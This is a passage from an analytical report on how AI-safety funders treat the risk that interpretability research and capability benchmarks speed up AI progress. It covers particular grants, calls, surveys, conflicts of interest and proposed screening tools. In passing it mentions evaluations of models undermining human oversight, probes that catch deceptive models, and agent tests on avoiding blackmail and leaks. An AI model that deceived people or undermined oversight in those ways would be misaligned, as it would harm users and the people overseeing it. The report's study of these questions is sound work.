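The awards are better evidence than the criteria of how the programme treats capability gains. In February 2026 it announced its first 60 grants, which seem to be its latest. One went to the Stanford optimiser project, and UK AISI's public description of the award lists faster training and better performance among the aims. The reviewers evidently didn't regard an openly stated capability gain as disqualifying, and may have thought a more predictable optimiser was worth the risk. Their discussion is private, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone disagreed.

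The programme's backers have reasons to tolerate spillover. OpenAI is providing £5.6 million of the £27 million, or about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A company that builds frontier models is unlikely to ask for a rule against findings that would improve them, although it might not want its competitors to have those findings. At the launch, the government argued that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. For a funder that wants wider adoption, safer models that sell better are a success, as they are for Schmidt Sciences.

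The February announcement also promised a second round. UK AISI said at one point that it expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, and at another that a similar programme that year was unlikely, but it is unclear which came first. If it runs another round, new staff will probably do much of the judging. Whatever Irving's team learned about borderline cases such as the Stanford optimiser will be hard to pass on unless somebody wrote it down.

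### Computing power from the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, gives researchers computing time instead of money. Its cluster has 256 A100 graphics chips, a type that AI companies have used to train large models. Academics who study a large model's internals need to run it themselves, and many can't afford to. The publications CAIS lists for the cluster include interpretability work from the labs of David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov. Open Philanthropy funded both researchers after its 2021 call.

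On its *Compute Cluster* page, CAIS welcomes research on the safety of machine learning and will consider other subjects with "appropriate justification of the impact on ML safety". The page has no question about capabilities, which is surprising because CAIS researchers have published a checklist that covers them. CAIS has closed the application form, so its questions are no longer public.

CAIS asks for a justification similar to the theory of impact that Open Philanthropy requires, and a study of how models learn from their context would meet both requirements equally easily. CAIS's cluster has 256 chips, which is enough for small-model experiments like those behind H3.

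By September 2025 CAIS was accepting new outside users on its computing cluster only if they already had a grant from Schmidt Sciences for AI safety research. This saves CAIS a lot of reviewing, but it also makes access depend largely on another funder's judgement. Schmidt Sciences doesn't list capabilities spillover among the criteria for its interpretability pilot, so a project could receive both money and computing power without anyone having asked about that risk.

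CAIS is nonetheless better placed than most funders to respond to an unexpected gain in performance. A foundation that has paid for a year's research may not hear about the gain until the next report. CAIS has a team that supports the cluster's users while their experiments are running, and it can withdraw computing time the same day.

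## How the same funders treat work that aims at capabilities or measures them

The funders' published criteria for interpretability research contain no test for capability spillover. Perhaps they rarely put such risks in writing for any kind of project. Open Philanthropy has also funded OpenAI, tests of what AI agents can do, and a research group that tracks AI progress, all of which have a much more obvious link to capabilities. It published a clear warning about speeding up AI only for the agent tests, in a 2023 call for benchmarks.

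### The OpenAI grant of 2017

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years in general support for OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. OpenAI could spend the money on anything, and Open Philanthropy (2017) noted that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and more study of future policy problems.

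Open Philanthropy chose to fund OpenAI partly because OpenAI worked on capabilities. It wanted close involvement with an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the field and employed top researchers. It thought safety research would need support inside such organisations. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

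Open Philanthropy acknowledged one disagreement with OpenAI, which had begun by stressing that AI should be spread widely. Open Philanthropy thought it might be important to keep some breakthroughs secure. This disagreement was about who gets the technology, and the published explanation does not discuss whether the $30 million might make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether OpenAI seemed to be a "significant positive force for reducing potential risks", which could have covered the question. It also wrote that it could not easily communicate its full thinking, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication, so the private discussion may have been franker.

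OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead. A safety-only grant might not have changed much, because OpenAI could have moved its own money from safety to other work, but it would have given Open Philanthropy a budget line to check.

An early essay against the grant, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, raised a different objection. It described the grant as buying a board seat, and its author feared that presenting ordinary capabilities work as a route to safe superintelligence would divert money and attention from organisations working on the long-term problem.

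People later argued about what OpenAI would have done without the grant. One defender of the grant, who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started anyway. The defender thought it would probably have raised its next round and created its for-profit company a little before 2019, or its first backers would have given more.

Someone replied that frontier research depends on luck, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. Then a $30 million grant would give a laboratory with no other money a 26% chance of a breakthrough. If the laboratory already had $200 million, the grant would raise its chance only from about 87% to 90%. OpenAI's first backers had talked of giving up to $1 billion, and with that much money, the grant would have made almost no difference.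 The defender thought the whole comparison was wrong, because investors fund laboratories on a good story and small milestones, without waiting for a breakthrough.

The benefits are just as hard to measure. The same defender said Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to show what any one board member changed. Karnofsky has since acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world.

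This explanation was much fuller than the sentence or two that Open Philanthropy usually published about an interpretability grant. It made clear that the money would support capabilities research and why the funder accepted that, but it included no estimate of the harm.

### A written warning in 2023

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) to test AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, so it can carry out tasks as well as give advice about them. Open Philanthropy says it expected to give $300,000 to $3 million per project and had granted $25 million by July 2024.

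Experts disagreed about whether AI agents would soon outperform people at most jobs, and most existing tests only asked models self-contained questions. Open Philanthropy wanted the hardest tasks in new tests to take a human expert several hours or more. Good results on such tasks should then make sceptics more worried, while bad results should somewhat reassure experts who were already worried.

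Open Philanthropy also warned that such benchmarks might do harm by "accelerating extremely powerful and dangerous AI". Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, thought this could happen because good scores could reveal commercial uses and attract investment, and because researchers could use the tests to compare different architectures or training methods. Open Philanthropy called the risks real but decided that the benefits outweighed them.

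Before going ahead, Cotra checked this judgement by sending a survey to 47 experienced people working on catastrophic risks from AI. She was worried about the unilateralist's curse, in which a project that most informed people consider harmful happens anyway because the most optimistic funder acts alone. She told them that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits outweighed this. Of the 30 who replied, 11 were positive about the plan, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Eleven of the 30 said their first instinct was to feel torn.

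One critic thought an independent party should have run the survey, because Cotra had a lot of influence over the field's funding, chose the recipients, told them what she wanted to launch and could see who had answered. The respondents who agreed to be named included her husband, Paul Christiano, and her colleague Luke Muehlhauser. Even if all 17 people who didn't answer were opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour, but a different list of recipients could have given a different result.

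Oliver Habryka, the Long-Term Future Fund manager who had been "very worried" about spillover, leaned positive. He thought that grants of under $1 million for small fine-tuning runs were probably good, but that a $5 million run to train frontier models on many games would be bad. He was less sure whether generic interpretability research was cost-effective, or even whether it did more good than harm, though he guessed that it did. His doubt may have been partly about whether interpretability works, but it suggests that a survey about interpretability could have been at least as useful as this one. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have done one.

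The call also barred researchers from applying for money mainly to design better agents, although they could improve one incidentally while establishing what existing models could do. Like the ban in Schmidt Sciences' multi-agent call, this rule would not exclude an interpretability study whose findings help other people build stronger systems. The slides for a webinar about this call and a related one, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, include one on "capabilities externalities". The presenter suggested keeping some benchmarks unreleased as a precaution, but personally thought that for most benchmarks, agreement about capabilities and better governance were worth the acceleration.

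Some of the money still went to people who build agents. Open Philanthropy gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based office work led by Graham Neubig, who had co-founded a company developing an open-source software agent. Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, whose stated aim was to build intelligent agents. A critic cited both grants as support for capabilities researchers. The grants appear to comply with the rule, which applied to a project's main output and not to the grantee's other work.

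A more sympathetic commenter argued that a new benchmark mostly replaces another target developers would have aimed at, while the public information it provides would not otherwise exist. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Open Philanthropy's own reason for the call, which was that almost no existing benchmarks tested these abilities. Developers therefore had few equally good targets to use instead.

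### The 2025 call on capability evaluations

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy again announced funding for measuring AI capabilities, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million. It offered money for harder benchmarks, research on how to run and interpret tests, and ways to let outside evaluators examine companies' models securely.

The new benchmarks had to measure abilities relevant to a global catastrophe. Open Philanthropy listed automated AI research, mastery of unfamiliar adversarial environments, hacking, and abilities that could help a model undermine human oversight. It preferred a test of hacking to one of general programming. This probably reduces spillover, since fewer customers will pay for better hacking than for better programming. Automated AI research is the exception; the funder noted that companies have strong economic incentives to improve it because it would speed up all their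 other work. According to Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group* (2024), Open Philanthropy had already given the group $1,052,500 for tests of this ability under the 2023 call.

The main argument for the 2025 call was that governments and companies had begun to make plans that depend on test results. For example, a company might promise to pause training if its model could automate most AI research. The company could then pause unnecessarily if the test is too easy, or miss the danger if it is too narrow. Open Philanthropy worried that existing evaluations weren't good enough to base such plans on.

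The funder did not repeat its 2023 warning or its exclusion of projects to build better agents. The closest it came was inviting guidance on how to avoid "turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets". It would fund work on that question, but it did not require other grantees to avoid the problem. It did require researchers to leave some test questions out of published benchmarks. It said this was to keep models from seeing the answers in training, which would spoil the measurement, though withholding the questions would also make them harder to train on.

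Other features of a good test could increase spillover. The funder preferred fine-grained scores to pass or fail, and tasks that give an agent feedback along the way. Suppose two versions of an agent both fail a ten-step task, one after three steps and the other after six. Both get the same pass-or-fail score, but with partial credit an evaluator can see that the second is closer to being dangerous. A developer can also use partial credit to choose which version to keep, or as a reward in training.

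Open Philanthropy also asked how much performance improves with each extra unit of effort on prompting, tools or fine-tuning. An evaluator needs this information to estimate the most a model could do, and a company would use it to decide where to spend its money.

The staff may have thought that the survey had settled the matter, since the 2025 call recommended the earlier call as useful reading. A sceptic commented under the announcement that companies' safety frameworks were only for show, and Open Philanthropy's representative replied that companies were not the main audience for the results. That is a reasonable answer about governance, but companies can use a published benchmark even if they are not its main audience.

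By 2025, Open Philanthropy let individual grantmakers judge the side effects of evaluations, as it did with interpretability. The 2023 warning was therefore not a lasting rule for research that measures capabilities.

### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects data on AI models, chips and spending, and builds benchmarks. Its largest listed donor is Open Philanthropy, counting donations under both of that funder's names. The donations on Epoch AI's funding page total about $47.8 million from June 2022 to October 2026. One published explanation, Good Ventures' *Epoch AI* (2025), says in two sentences that a $4.1 million grant supports research on the pace of AI progress and its economic effects. Like the short pages on interpretability grants, it doesn't discuss capability risk.

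FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, is Epoch's best-known benchmark. When it came out in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. The next month, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25%, and the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported that mathematicians who had written problems for it had not known about OpenAI's funding.

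Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was holding back for independent tests. Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It could have told contributors that an AI company was paying, but admitted that it had not done so systematically. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said there was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

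Critics replied that OpenAI could benefit from the FrontierMath problems without training on them. If Epoch ran the test, OpenAI would learn only how each finished model scored, but with its own copy, OpenAI could test hundreds of small experimental models and keep whichever changes raised the score. One defender thought informing the world about AI's progress was probably worth some acceleration, while others thought OpenAI probably already had hard problems. Nobody outside OpenAI was well placed to measure how much FrontierMath had helped.

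This risk depends on the contract, which a funder can read in advance. A funder could ask a benchmark developer who will own the test, who can run it and how often, and get definite answers, but it can't find out in advance who will use a paper on induction heads. The contributors' objection was also partly about consent, because some of them might have refused to write problems for a company to use. Interpretability researchers rarely face that problem, since they publish their findings for everyone.

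Epoch AI promised in *What is Epoch?* (2025) to own its future benchmarks, disclose their funders and offer AI companies equal access. Equal access makes comparisons between companies fairer, but it doesn't prevent benchmarks from accelerating capabilities, and it may add to the acceleration if five companies use a test to improve their models instead of one. Other safety funders have since supported the same line of work, including Schmidt Sciences, which paid for a pilot of a FrontierMath set of open problems in December 2025.

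### The departures to Mechanize

Besiroglu left Epoch in 2025 to start Mechanize with two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Mechanize aims to "enable the full automation of the economy". The company described its potential market as the wages of every worker in the world, about $60 trillion a year.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic took the news as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding into frontier capabilities work. According to Arab Times, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told the founders that he respected their work at Epoch but expected the automation of most labour to be a huge loss for most people.

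The most serious charge was that people had taken money meant to make AI safer and used what they learned to speed it up, so donors had paid for the opposite of what they wanted. One critic first suggested that Open Philanthropy had funded Mechanize, then withdrew that claim and argued only that Open Philanthropy's money had paid the founders' salaries while they studied the economics of automation. There seems to be no public evidence that the founders built Mechanize's product at Epoch.

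Besiroglu argued that automation would bring explosive growth and that wages could rise in jobs that AI cannot do. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) later complained that critics accuse them of destroying the world but do not agree on a standard argument they could answer.

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, replied for the organisation. He wrote that Epoch AI was not an incubator and that staff with different beliefs would naturally leave to do different things. A co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, and Besiroglu and three other employees had left for Mechanize. Sevilla also conceded that many of Epoch's projects might advance AI. He said Epoch was "decidedly neutral" on whether that would be good, and would take on such work as long as its main purpose was to inform the public.

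A donor who fears faster AI progress could still support Epoch on those terms, but would have to trust that the information is worth more than the harm. One commenter thought the lesson of the episode was that funders should examine an organisation's work as a whole, not only the proposal in front of them. That advice also applies to interpretability groups, particularly when a grant is for general support.

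Coefficient Giving evidently did not see the episode as a reason to stop funding Epoch. In 2026, it gave Epoch more than $26 million, including $22.7 million in October. That was over half of its total support for Epoch to date. By then, Epoch had said publicly that its projects might advance AI. The funder may have thought the information was worth this risk, or that somebody else would have hired the founders anyway.

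### Ties to AI companies

Some grantmakers have had close personal ties to the companies that would benefit from faster progress. When Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI, OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties at the end of its explanation of the grant.

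The disclosure matters more than its placement suggests, because Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers' views in deciding that OpenAI and DeepMind best met its criteria. It also talked to other AI laboratories and safety groups. It did not say whether anyone with a personal tie had stepped aside from the decision.

In 2023, Cotra barred ARC Evals, a group that tested AI agents and later became METR, from applying for Open Philanthropy's benchmark grants. Her husband, Christiano, ran the group's parent organisation. Open Philanthropy disclosed the marriage in the call for the grants, which named METR's tasks as an example of eligible work.

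A funder can less easily deal with financial ties by excluding one applicant. A critic on LessWrong complained that Dustin Moskovitz, the source of much of Open Philanthropy's money, had invested in Anthropic, and that employees might also gain from faster AI progress. The critic took this as a reason not to trust the funder on AI safety. A stake in an AI company could make a grantmaker too relaxed about spillover from interpretability and benchmarks, since the company might profit from both.

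Epoch AI has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It says that it discloses industry sponsorship and considers whether it will have full editorial control before accepting a partner. It defends the shares by arguing that if AI advances quickly, they should rise just as the public needs better information, giving Epoch more money when its work matters most. The shares also give Epoch a financial interest in AI companies doing well.

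These ties don't predict very well who will discuss acceleration. Cotra had one of the closest ties, yet she gave the most explicit warning and then asked dozens of people whether she was wrong. Disclosure helps readers look for bias, but they can't learn from it whether the grantmaker would have decided differently without the tie.

### Why the written treatment differs

The table compares what Open Philanthropy published about the 2017 grant and the four calls.

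| Year | Work | Warning that the funding might speed up AI? | Exclusion of projects to build more capable systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | General support for OpenAI | No | No |
| 2021 | Interpretability and other alignment research | No | No |
| 2023 | Benchmarks for AI agents | Yes | Yes |
| 2025 | Interpretability and other technical safety research | No | No general exclusion |
| 2025 | Capability evaluations | No | No |

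Funders may expect interpretability to cause less spillover than benchmarks do. A developer can use a good benchmark on the day it appears, but the work on induction heads was of no use until someone designed a new architecture. That expectation would help explain the contrast between the 2023 call and the interpretability calls. It would also fit Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call on groups of agents, which banned capabilities work when the foundation's interpretability pilot did not. But it can't explain the OpenAI grant, whose recipient mainly did capabilities research.

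Part of the pattern may be that reviewers ask fewer questions about projects labeled "interpretability" because the word makes them sound safe. The best evidence is that Open Philanthropy refused in 2023 to fund projects mainly about designing better agents, but in 2025 welcomed white-box capability elicitation, which can also make an existing model more useful. The label can't explain the whole pattern, because the OpenAI grant and the 2025 evaluation call didn't have it and neither came with a warning.

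The third possibility, that funders judge everything by its expected benefit, fits the decisions best. Open Philanthropy accepted capabilities research at OpenAI to gain influence, and it accepted faster progress in 2023 to get better information. By the same reasoning, it could accept some spillover from interpretability to get better oversight. This only partly agrees with the Long-Term Future Fund managers' view that deliberate capabilities work matters far more than side effects, since Open Philanthropy was willing to fund some of the deliberate work too.

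A funder that weighs benefits against harms has to estimate the harms, but Open Philanthropy let outsiders see that it had tried only in 2023. That seems to have depended heavily on Cotra, who believed that acceleration was harmful and said so. Catherine Brewer and Alex Lawsen drafted the 2025 evaluation call and thanked Cotra for her input, but the call did not include her warning. Max Nadeau, who had helped present the 2023 call and answered questions about paying for more capable agents, later became a programme officer for technical AI safety. He could have raised the same questions about an interpretability proposal, but applicants would not have known from the 2025 call to expect them.

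## Proposed tests for spillover and what a screen would cost

A funder that wanted to check proposals for capability spillover could start with three published tools: a checklist, a statistical test and a procedure for deciding what to publish. Researchers wrote these for other researchers, so each needs some adapting for grantmakers.

### The checklist

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes a sheet of 15 questions for researchers to answer about their own papers. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently limit humanity's future. Dan Hendrycks held an Open Philanthropy fellowship at the time, but Open Philanthropy's 2025 call included no such questions.

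Most of the first eight questions are about how the work would reduce risk, and the next six are about spillover. The table gives plausible answers for two interpretability proposals, one to build a probe that detects lies and one to study how models learn from their context, as the induction heads paper did.

| Question | Probe for lies | Learning from context |
|---|---|---|
| 9. How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | People could catch a model deceiving them | People could better predict what a model will do |
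| 10. How could it hasten capabilities? | It might reveal knowledge the model isn't using | Designers could build the same ability into a cheaper architecture |
| 11. Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on? | No | Possibly |
| 12. Does it help research on general prediction, efficiency, reasoning or similar goals? | No | Yes |
| 13. Does the ability go with general intelligence in people? | No | Yes |
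| 14. Does safety improve along with other capabilities or the study of AI? | Possibly | Yes |

Unlike the published criteria of Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, the checklist distinguishes between these proposals. But almost all interpretability research advances the study of AI, so most applicants would have to answer yes to question 14. Hendrycks and Mazeika set no pass mark and warn that no single answer is decisive. A funder that rejected every proposal with three yes answers would reject a lot of good reverse-engineering work.

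Applicants also have to judge their own work. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sheet for one of their earlier papers, on whether agents behave morally in text games. Under question 10, they reported making a popular software library generate text faster, which helps capabilities research, but they left the box for question 12 empty because the change was minor and other tools offered similar speedups. That seems fair, but a reviewer would probably not have known about the speedup if they hadn't mentioned it.

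Experts can misjudge a whole field. In a 2022 forum post, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote that research on making models transparent was having no impact on capabilities, but Fu and colleagues published H3, a counterexample, later that year. Hendrycks and Woodside were more cautious about lie detection, which might uncover hidden knowledge that developers could use.

Some interpretability researchers now want their work to improve models. Christopher Potts, one of Open Philanthropy's grantees, argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that studies of attention have already led to many fundamental improvements. He wants methods with "a clear path from analysis to improvement". *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that the field doesn't reward practical value enough. An honest applicant who followed this advice would often have to answer yes to questions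 11 and 12, even if the project was also good for safety.

Researchers already write statements about the effects of their papers, but these seldom seem to cover spillover. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how researchers score explanations of a model's parts, answers "not applicable" to a conference's question about effects on society. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) and *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) both warn that people could use knowledge of a model's internals to manipulate it. None of these statements mentions faster progress in capabilities. This is a tiny sample, but it suggests that a funder would have to ask about capabilities explicitly.

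### Improving safety relative to capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend measuring a method's effects on both safety and general ability. Suppose an image classifier detects 60% of unusual inputs and labels 76% of ordinary pictures correctly. One new method raises detection to 70% without changing labeling accuracy. Another raises detection to 70% and labeling accuracy to 80%. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer the first method, because greater general ability can make a model either safer or more dangerous.

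Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers improve the ratio of safety to capabilities, and that more cautious researchers avoid capability gains altogether. Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many others are already advancing capabilities, and that safety researchers can use the resulting models when they become available.

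A funder shouldn't rank proposals by their ratio of safety to capabilities alone. Suppose one project would produce 10 units of safety and 2 of capabilities, and another 2 units of safety and 0.2 of capabilities. The second has the better ratio, 10 to 1 against 5 to 1. But if a unit of capabilities does as much harm as a unit of safety does good, the first project has a net benefit of 8 units and the second 1.8.

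### The capabilities correlation

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything that a model's general ability doesn't already explain. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability gain as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medicine and common sense among other subjects. They put the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them PC₁, the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differed most. Multiplying a model's row by these weights reduces its 12 scores to one:

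capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single score accounted for about 71% of the variance in the results. The researchers then ranked the models by capabilities score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. When no models tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80%.

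| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power and doing harm in text games | −49.9% |
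| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four safety benchmarks look much like further tests of capability. Ren and colleagues count any correlation under 40% as low. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so developers can't expect to fix it by making models more capable.

A funder could see the same calibration project as safety or as capabilities work, depending on which measure the applicant chose. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. One measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy, while another common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5%.

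This is also why the test suits benchmarks better than proposals. Suppose an applicant wants to study how a model represents falsehoods and use the finding to raise its TruthfulQA score. A reviewer could object that a larger model would probably score higher anyway. If the applicant promised to reduce sycophancy instead, that objection would no longer apply, but the research and most of its findings would be the same. The correlation is a property of the benchmark, measured across existing models. A reviewer can't use it to predict what other people will do with a future finding, and a study of induction heads may not involve a safety benchmark at all.

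Reviewers can't safely guess the correlation either, since Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would have a low one. A low correlation also doesn't make a benchmark good. The test is most useful to a funder when an applicant wants to build a benchmark or promises to improve a score that others have already checked.

### What newer studies add

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of comparison with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more closely related to capability scores than to scores on other tests of the same safety concept. One widely reported bias test appeared to measure reasoning. The pattern held for models from before and after October 2024, so Ren and colleagues' warning still applies, although the models they tested are now out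 of date.

The scoring method also mattered, because benchmarks graded by a language model tended to have correlated scores whatever they were supposed to test. A low correlation with capabilities may therefore partly reflect a difference in how the benchmarks were graded.

The study took about 1,050 hours on high-end AI chips, which is a lot for a small grantee. But Desai and colleagues released their data, so anyone can run a new benchmark on some of the same models and compare the results using little compute. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences have all supported members of the team, so these funders could easily find advisers on the method.

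Correlations measured on only a few models can be badly misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared safety benchmarks for AI agents. With seven models, a test of recognising harmless behaviour and a test of refusing harmful tasks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A funder should be sceptical when an applicant reports a low capabilities correlation from half a dozen models.

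Wang and colleagues also found that general knowledge predicted how well agents completed ordinary tasks (+0.60) but had no consistent relationship with safety. More knowledgeable models did somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), but this figure weakened to −0.16 when the researchers added newer models. A funder that relied on such a figure would have to keep updating it as new models came out.

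### Review before publication

Funders can avoid some of this guesswork by waiting for results. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) proposes deciding how widely to share each finding once it exists. H3 was one reason they wrote the post, according to a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*.

They say a finding could advance capabilities by improving a model directly, inspiring someone else's design, or helping engineers test changes faster. They knew of no case where a finding had directly improved a model, and two where one had inspired a design. But they feared that interpretability had done little for capabilities only because it wasn't yet good enough to do much for anything. If so, better tools would help both safety and capabilities.

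Hobbhahn and Chan propose sharing risky results in steps. Researchers would first send a result privately to a few trusted people. The researchers could then post it on a forum where many readers care about alignment, release a preprint, and finally submit it to a conference. Hobbhahn and Chan think fundamental insights need the most caution because they can change architectures or training. They consider probing less risky, and finding another circuit of a familiar kind very low risk.

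Publishing lets many people build on one another's work, which alignment probably needs. Newcomers can't learn from private documents, and academics need papers for their careers. Publishing also lets other researchers find mistakes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods that couldn't be compared directly. If the first team had shown its paper only to a few friends, a safety team might have relied on a conclusion that was only partly right.

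However, nobody can take back a published idea, and most people who read machine learning papers care more about capabilities than about alignment. Hobbhahn and Chan also expect a few findings to have most of the impact, so a laboratory that has published five papers without doing harm has learned little about whether the sixth will be harmful.

The people they consulted disagreed. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought choosing what to research matters more than choosing what to publish, since work that would do harm if published is usually not worth doing. He thought worrying about fundamental insights that someone else might build on was too difficult and too paralysing. Stephen Casper also thought it was often better to avoid work that is too risky to publish. Nate Soares wanted a large interpretability community that shares research freely among its members, keeps it from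 everyone else and promises not to use it to advance capabilities.

Nanda's and Casper's position favours screening proposals, because a funder can most easily influence the choice of research before paying for it. But screening works badly for findings like induction heads, because nobody could confidently predict how useful they would be to people designing model architectures. Soares's plan would handle such findings, but it would cut the field off from most universities. A commenter who taught at the University of Melbourne instead wanted to recruit academics aggressively, arguing that they will publish something anyway and that interpretability is better than ordinary capabilities work.

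Showing the induction heads study privately to a trusted reader first might have helped, since someone who worked on architectures could have seen the use for it. But the study came from Anthropic, so people with a commercial interest in the result were already close to it. Commenters argued at length about whether Anthropic's interpretability team felt pressure to help its capabilities colleagues, and none could settle the question from outside. A foundation-funded university group has less of this problem.

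More recent work has identified sensitive subjects but hasn't settled how to handle them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Open Philanthropy invited closely related elicitation research the same year. Sharkey and colleagues list the safe communication of interpretability results as an open problem. A funder that required review before publication would have to choose the reviewers and set them a deadline.

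### How harmful spillover would have to be

The figures in this calculation and the next are illustrations. Let one unit be the progress that a year of research makes on the subject it is aimed at. Suppose a grant produces one unit of safety progress and r units of capability progress. If a unit of safety progress does an amount of good G, and a unit of capability progress does an amount of harm H, the grant is worth

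G − rH.

The grant does more harm than good only if H/G is greater than 1/r. Chan, at the Long-Term Future Fund, guessed that research is about ten times as effective at its own goal as at an incidental one, which suggests an r of 0.1. The harm from a unit of capability progress would then have to be more than ten times the good from a unit of safety progress.

| Capability progress per unit of safety progress | The grant is harmful if H/G is over |
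|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

A lie detector might belong in the first or second row, and a discovery about how models learn could belong in the third or fourth. The answer also depends on how many people already work in each field. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that publishing must help safety on balance, because far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability. If there are 1,000 safety researchers and 50,000 capabilities researchers, all equally productive, one person's work for a year adds 0.1% to safety progress but 0.002% to capability progress. If a year of progress by the whole capabilities field does as much harm as a year by the safety field does good, H/G is 1/50. Even a grant that contributed equally to both fields would then be clearly worthwhile.

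But nobody can measure H/G. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how an AI company divides its computing power, similarly calls the productivity of safety research a "number that nobody knows". If safety research is weak, G is small and the grant's benefit is easier to outweigh. The share r may also rise as AI systems do more of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure. If automation doubled what capabilities researchers could get from a finding but left its usefulness for safety unchanged, r would rise from 0.1 to 0.2, and the threshold would fall from ten to five.

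As RLHF suggests, the average spillover can be low even when a few projects have large spillovers. Suppose ten grants each produce one unit of safety progress. Nine have no spillover, and the tenth also produces one unit of capability progress, so the average r is 0.1. If H/G is 3, the first nine grants do 9 units of good and the tenth does 1 − 3 = −2, for a total of 7. The funder is right to support the field, but refusing the tenth grant would have raised the total to 9. Whether it should try to screen out such grants depends on how well it can identify them in advance.

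### When a screen pays

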